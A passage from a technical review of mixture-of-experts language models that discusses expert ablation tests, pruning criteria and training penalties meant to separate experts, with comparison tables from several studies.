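Experts added later usually lowered the loss less. In OLMoE's layer 16, adding the second expert lowered it by 0.091 and adding the eighth lowered it by 0.003. In all three models, the largest reduction was in the final layer. Later layers may partly compensate for an expert missing from an earlier one, so a small effect in an early layer doesn't show that the expert learned nothing distinctive.

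Geometric fit did not predict these effects well. In DeepSeek-MoE's layer 7, the chosen experts fitted their tokens far better than alternatives did, with the highest ratio of any layer in the study. Yet adding the five lower-ranked experts there lowered the loss by only about 0.002 in total, and no single addition had a clear effect. In Mixtral's layer 8, the chosen experts fitted only slightly better than alternatives, but adding the second expert clearly helped. DeepSeek-MoE's two shared experts, which ran throughout, may have supplied much of what its routed experts would otherwise have added.

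An improvement doesn't rule out duplication either. Suppose two identical experts each have a weight of 0.5. If a test omits one without raising the other's weight, the layer's output halves and the loss may well rise. Replacing an expert is more informative than omitting it because the layer still adds up the same number of outputs. In seven of nine layers, replacing the top-ranked expert raised the loss more than replacing all the lower-ranked ones together. In the other two, layers 8 and 16 of OLMoE, replacing the lower-ranked experts raised the loss more, and the difference in layer 16 was 0.085.

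Tian and colleagues also trained two small model designs from scratch. One used one of four experts per token, each with an intermediate size of 1,024, and the other used two of eight experts half that size. Total parameters and computation differed by less than 0.04%. Across three random seeds, the average loss was 5.225 with one active expert and 5.124 with two. The difference of 0.102 barely varied between seeds and amounts to about 10% lower perplexity with two active experts.

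If the eight smaller experts always ran in the same four pairs, the second design would be nearly equivalent to the first. The improvement therefore probably comes from the freedom to combine smaller experts in different ways, or from easier training. It doesn't show that running two experts is better than running one when everything else is equal, since the number and size of the experts changed too. The models trained on only 20 million tokens, so the difference could change with longer training.

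### Choosing experts to prune

Developers prune experts to save memory. The prediction results are evidence against choosing which experts to prune by input overlap alone. Tian and colleagues recommend using similarity to pick candidates, then testing each removal with the experts that would remain. Removing one expert also changes which experts the others are combined with, so removing two experts together may harm a model even if removing either one alone would not.

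Liu's proposed alternative, Jacobian alignment, is untested. The published values suggest that nearly every pair of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE would count as distinct, and that ranking the pairs could amount to ranking noise.

Comparing experts in pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If one expert's output is always the sum of four perpendicular outputs of equal length from other experts, its cosine with each of them is only 0.5. The model could still do without that expert whenever the other four run, if their routing weights rise to compensate.

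A fair test of any criterion would compare several ways of removing the same number of experts from the same model: by input overlap, by Jacobian alignment, by similarity of outputs on the tokens the experts receive, and at random. Jacobian alignment would be useful if removing experts by it raised the loss clearly less than the other methods did.

### Penalties on weights and outputs

Researchers can also test whether separation matters by training for it. Kim measured how the penalty on weight overlap affected perplexity. These runs used a penalty strength of 0.001, which had raised the overlap to 39% above the baseline instead of reducing it.

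| Training text | Seeds | Perplexity without penalty | Perplexity with penalty | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3 | 3.76 ± 0.02 | 3.73 ± 0.05 | −0.9% |
| TinyStories | 5 | 5.94 ± 0.08 | 6.00 ± 0.32 | +0.9% |
| Penn Treebank | 3 | 6.17 ± 0.95 | 5.74 ± 1.11 | −7.0% |

The apparent improvement on Penn Treebank is smaller than the variation between seeds. On TinyStories the penalty quadrupled that variation, and the change in the average wasn't significant (p = 0.73). Kim concludes that penalising weight overlap is unreliable. The experiment provides little evidence about whether separating the weights helps, because the penalty didn't separate them. The penalty was also tiny at this strength, adding a total of only about 0.0001 across all six layers to a prediction loss of about 1.8 on TinyStories.

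Guo and colleagues penalised overlap in outputs instead. If two chosen experts produce outputs $a$ and $b$ for the same token, the loss for the projection of $a$ onto $b$ is

$$\left\|\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b\right\|^2=\|a\|^2\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the outputs. A second loss rewards routing weights that vary more from token to token. Guo and colleagues used both losses, together with the usual auxiliary loss, to fine-tune three pretrained models. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples for one benchmark and trained small additions to the router and experts instead of all their weights. The next table averages the scores on 11 benchmarks.

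| Model | Auxiliary loss only | Best of three other methods | With both new losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 24.8 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Moonlight | 44.3 | 45.2 | 48.7 |

The new method had the best score in 29 of 33 comparisons, and each of the two losses helped on its own. The gains were much larger than Kim's, but the baseline was weak. Dropping the auxiliary loss without adding anything also improved performance, although it made the load far less even, with MaxVio rising from 2.48 to 6.14 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

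Fine-tuning may also have harmed some abilities. After fine-tuning with the new losses, DeepSeek-MoE scored 33.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with the 45.0% that Dai and colleagues reported for the model before fine-tuning. They put five solved examples in the prompt, which may explain part of the difference. But on this benchmark, the new losses may have limited the damage from fine-tuning rather than added knowledge.

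Experts can reduce the output penalty without specialising. Halving the length of every output cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any angle, though the prediction loss discourages such shrinking. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) avoids this problem by using a loss based on the squared cosine, which doesn't depend on length, and applies it to every pair of experts. Guo and colleagues' version doesn't penalise two experts that never process the same token, even if they are identical.

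### A penalty on shared tokens

*Function Over Form* penalises experts for receiving the same tokens and applies no penalty to their weights or outputs. It calculates the Hamming distance between every pair of experts. Since the sum of these distances is fixed, penalising the sum of their squares pushes the distances towards equality.

In the duplicated arrangement of four tokens and four experts described earlier, the distances were 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and their squares add up to 64. In the varied arrangement they were 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 48. The loss is therefore lower for the varied arrangement, although both have perfectly balanced loads.

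The researchers compared this loss with other routing methods in models with 4.8 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured how similarly the experts responded to the same tokens, using the square root of centred kernel alignment on the experts' intermediate activations. The penalty on shared tokens and the auxiliary loss in the table both use statistics from the global batch.

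| Method | Average of six benchmarks | Perplexity | Similarity, layer 4 | Similarity, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-based balancing | 24.6 | 8.462 | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| Auxiliary loss | 24.3 | 8.460 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Perpendicular router vectors | 23.1 | 8.466 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Penalty on shared tokens | 25.6 | 8.443 | 0.086 | 0.071 |

The penalty on shared tokens gave the best predictions, but similarity between experts doesn't explain how the methods ranked. Perpendicular router vectors led to the least similar experts in layer 4 and the worst scores. Bias-based balancing led to by far the most similar experts and the second-best benchmark average.

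*Function Over Form* attributes the poor result of perpendicular router vectors to collapse, in which a few experts received most of the tokens. Making the vectors perpendicular separates the directions the router responds to, but doesn't ensure that tokens lie along all of them. Omi and colleagues, however, obtained better perplexity with perpendicular router vectors than with an auxiliary loss.

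A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 48.8 on benchmarks with the penalty on shared tokens, 48.2 with bias-based balancing and 47.1 with the auxiliary loss. The penalty improved perplexity over the auxiliary loss by only about 0.2% at both model sizes, and the paper does not report variation between repeated runs. In a smaller model, the penalty did slightly worse than bias-based balancing with 32 experts per layer and better with 64 or 128.

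The new loss also acts as a balancing loss. The paper proves that if all pairs of experts are equally far apart, every expert receives the same number of tokens. (The proof doesn't cover the case where exactly half of the experts run on each token.) Equal distances spread the overlap between experts evenly across pairs, but they don't reduce the total overlap, which is fixed. The paper nonetheless interprets them as optimal specialisation, on the grounds that every pair then shares as few tokens as possible. Even a router that chose experts at random would produce nearly equal distances on a large batch. The loss therefore discourages collapse and fixed partnerships, but any meaningful division of the tokens has to come from learning to predict text.

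The researchers used a very small penalty, and the load stayed much less even than with bias-based balancing. The better scores could come from more varied combinations of experts, the looser constraint on load, or both. An auxiliary loss weak enough to give the same MaxVio would be a useful comparison.

### Separation, balance and easier training

The penalties that improved scores act on how the model processes real tokens, through either the outputs of the chosen experts or which experts run together. Kim's penalty acts on a whole weight matrix, including directions that the inputs may hardly use. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but it is not established because the studies also differ in model size, training stage and baseline.

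Nguyen and colleagues' theorem shows that predictions can be accurate without separated experts, so when a separation penalty improves predictions, there may be another explanation. Guo and colleagues' routing loss makes the router more decisive, which could help even if the experts stayed the same. The penalty in *Function Over Form* changes both the load and the pairing of experts. SD-MoE's gains may come partly from easier optimisation.

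Dai and colleagues' blocking test could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train models with and without a penalty, tune the learning rate for each, match their load balance and final loss, and then block the top-ranked experts in both. If the penalty had made the experts harder to replace, performance should drop more in the model trained with it, particularly on the kinds of text that the blocked experts usually process. If performance dropped equally in both models, better scores in ordinary training would more likely come from balance or optimisation.
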